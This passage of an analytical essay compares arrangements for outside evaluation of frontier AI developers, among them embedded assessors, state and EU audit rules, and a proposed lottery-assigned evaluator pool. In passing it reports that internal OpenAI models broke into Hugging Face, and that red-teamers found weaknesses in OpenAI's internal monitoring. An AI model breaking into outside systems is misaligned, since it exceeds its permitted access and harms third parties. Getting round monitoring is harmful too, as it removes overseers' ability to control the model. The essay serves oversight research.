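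Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce keeps editorial control but has to show OpenAI its report in advance, and OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

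The last restriction removes much of the public benefit of inside access, because outsiders cannot test internal models themselves, and it was internal models that broke into Hugging Face. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing for OpenAI.

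Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from its own staff.

Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can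 ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise, but he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. Both judgements seem right. METR can see the records of a whole training run, which is far more than an ordinary pre-release test allows, even without access to Slack.

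### Governments and the law

Government institutes avoid two of these conflicts, because the government appoints the testers and taxpayers pay them. But their access to models still depends on developers' cooperation, because neither Britain nor the United States has a statute requiring developers to submit models to them. A government can, however, press a company in ways that a non-profit cannot. It may also want its own country's companies to do well, and Kalkar and colleagues list political conflicts among the problems that need more research.

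Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Its law SB 315, codified in July 2026, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" from 2028. The developer hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to publish a framework. Developers write their own frameworks, so one with an undemanding framework might pass easily.

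Other states have mostly dealt with the supply of evaluators. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers by showing their expertise, independence and methods, but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut's pilot programme lets the state select up to five such organisations. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It had not become law by early December.

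The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI generally requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for developers are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code makes outside evaluation a normal part of compliance, but the developer has to find the evaluator.

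AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has no legal force. It sets out conditions for outside evaluations and gives evaluators a common way to disclose the terms they worked under, as Transluce intends to do. What evaluators disclose depends on how the standard's questions are worded. Bak-Coleman, for example, objected to its employment question, which covers only current jobs. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest but doesn't reduce it. OpenAI's protocols also mention cooling-off periods, which can reduce the conflict by stopping an assessor from moving straight into a job at the company.

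The table compares the arrangements. It omits Accenture's work at Anthropic, which is too new for most of its terms to be settled.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What it may see | Who sets the test | Redaction and delay | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The developer | The developer or the evaluator | Usually a nearly finished model | Mostly the evaluator | Depends on the contract | Usually nobody |
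| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, while Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | Much of what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR | Anthropic can redact preset categories but has no veto | Readers, from what METR can publish |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing | Selected models, records and, for some, staff | The assessor, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions and delays | A board committee reads Transluce's full findings |
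| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to show | The institute | Depends on the agreement | Usually nobody |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Evidence of compliance | The law and the developer's framework | Depends partly on the contract | No established body yet |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The model under evaluation | The evaluator, within the code's rules | Depends partly on the contract | The Commission can run its own evaluation |

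In every row of the table except those for the government institutes, the developer chooses the evaluator. Hardly anyone repeats an evaluator's work, so a lenient evaluator is unlikely to be caught.

### The dispute over terms

Brundage and colleagues want a profession of AI auditors, comparable to the accountants who check companies' finances. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they described the first level as the highest reached in current practice and recommended the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. They judged the upper two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

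They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would fill the last column of the table, which is now nearly empty.

Charnock and colleagues think developers should start embedded assessments at once instead of waiting for a profession to form. They recommend continuous access and a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body. As the practice matured, concerns that nobody dealt with would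 go to the government.

They also describe how hard the work can be, even on site. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators had too little time and too few people, and they could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

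Kalkar and colleagues see a danger in embedding itself. Developers already decide what outsiders assess, who does it and what they publish. If evaluation on these terms becomes normal, the field may serve developers more than the public (known as capture). They also object that current arrangements concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few leading models. The same model may screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and only the first use might need an independent check.

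So far, the evidence for this warning comes more from evaluators' incentives than from their conduct. METR wrote critical reviews of Anthropic even though it worked on the company's terms and one of the reviews was subject to a veto. But capture would probably happen gradually, as developers stopped inviting critical evaluators, and a year of reviews by one organisation is too little evidence to rule it out.

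Developers give reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says that some of the relevant information could help criminals or hostile states, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The security concern is genuine. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions against leaks. For example, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

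Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. Brundage and colleagues point out that accountants and potential buyers routinely examine confidential records under strict terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators on site and restricting what they can take away. They also mention that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering something embarrassing or illegal. A developer could present this worry as concern for its trade secrets, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone what counts as confidential.

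Expertise is the most difficult of the three. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need skills suited to the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A weak evaluator may miss a danger that the developer's own staff would have found. OpenAI therefore has reason to check evaluators' competence, but this does not mean that it alone should choose among the competent ones.

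### Re-runs and repeat business

The fifth prediction from the school evidence was that moving the marking to outsiders and barring selective re-runs would help more than hiding names. The new arrangements move some of the marking. At OpenAI, METR will design its own searches and experiments, while Transluce will mainly review tests that the company has designed, as a moderator reviews a school's marks. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. The outsiders found problems that the company had missed, as they had at Anthropic in March.

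None of these terms stops a developer from repeating a safety test after a disappointing result. Suppose the danger threshold is 20 and five runs score 14, 17, 18, 19 and 22. A developer that reported only the first run would make the model look comfortably safe. The average, 18, is also below the threshold, but the fifth run may mean the model can do the dangerous task with the right approach.

An embedded assessor could at least find the missing runs. METR will see test and monitoring records from one training run at OpenAI, and Transluce will see a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. Developers could make this check much easier by recording each planned test in advance and keeping every result in a log they cannot edit. That would be the nearest equivalent to New York's ban on re-scoring, and would reveal few secrets to an assessor who could already see the results.

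The sixth prediction was that evaluators would be less strict when the developer chooses and pays them. Nobody has yet tested this in AI. Anthropic will pay Accenture to work at the company, and donors will fund METR's work there, but the two will probably do different tasks. If Accenture reports fewer problems, it may have looked at safer parts of the company.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for future work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details, so Transluce has to judge OpenAI's work while hoping for better access to it. Transluce may well be strict anyway, since its reputation depends on that. Auditors in Illinois will depend on the developer for their fee as well, and the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

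### Assigning evaluators from a pool

A stricter design would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A public body would license qualified teams, and each developer would pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, such as a share of its spending on computing. For each developer, the body would exclude teams with ties to that company and choose one of the rest by lot for a two-year term. The developer could object to a team only by showing a specific security problem or conflict of interest, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes about redactions.

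A second team would then repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests. Neither the developer nor the first team would know which ones until the first report was complete. If a report contained 40 tests, the second team would repeat eight. The chance of catching at least one misleading result is:

chance of detection = 1 − (ways to pick 8 tests from the sound ones / ways to pick 8 tests from all 40)

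If only one result is misleading, the chance of catching it is 20%. The chance of catching at least one rises to 61% with four misleading results and 92% with ten. Re-checking a sample is therefore good at exposing a team that is often lenient, but poor at finding a single bad judgement. The public body should always re-check the few results on which a release decision depends, and choose the rest of the sample at random.

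Money would not be the main obstacle. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work, including risk assessments of several companies, could use about $5 million in 2026. Continuous work inside a company costs more. If it took $10 million a year for each developer, five developers would need $50 million, and re-checking a fifth of the work might add $10 million, for a total of $60 million. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year, on average, in its partnership with Accenture.

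Skilled people are scarcer. With teams of six, like those of METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI, five developers would need 30 assessors and perhaps six more for the re-checks. There would also have to be more teams in the pool than at work, or the draw would be too predictable. If eight teams had licences, but three had ties to a developer and only two of the others could study a model's internal workings, that developer could easily guess which team it would get. New teams would also need time to learn the developer's systems, so the term should last longer than a few months.

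Developers would have to accept evaluators they had not chosen and let a second team see some of the same secrets. Teams would also move between rivals, which creates a risk of leaks. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently think they can manage this risk with one trusted organisation, though they might reasonably worry more about eight organisations. Re-checking on the developer's own premises would reduce the number of copies of sensitive material.

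The Gujarat trial supports using assignment by lot, central payment and repeat tests together, but doesn't show that any of them would work alone. Sweden's experience suggests that several teams should repeat some of the same tests, in case one team is unusually strict. The Gujarat auditors also received a bonus for accuracy, which might suit tests that software marks, but not a judgement that a risk is "low".

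No school or audit trial has tested giving evaluators staff-like access. The closest example is the Italian observers, who sat in the classroom and copied out the answers themselves, but their job needed little expertise. The case for staff-like access therefore depends on evidence from AI, such as the weaknesses METR found in both companies' monitoring.

The public body could test the design before imposing it. Five developers are too few for a trial that treats some companies differently from others, but the body could divide the tests within each company. At each developer, a random 20 of the 40 tests would go to a team the developer had chosen and paid, and the other 20 to a team drawn by lot. Across the five companies, that would give 100 tests of each kind. A third group could repeat a sample from both without knowing which team had run which test. A difference as large as the one in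 Gujarat would probably be visible within a year.
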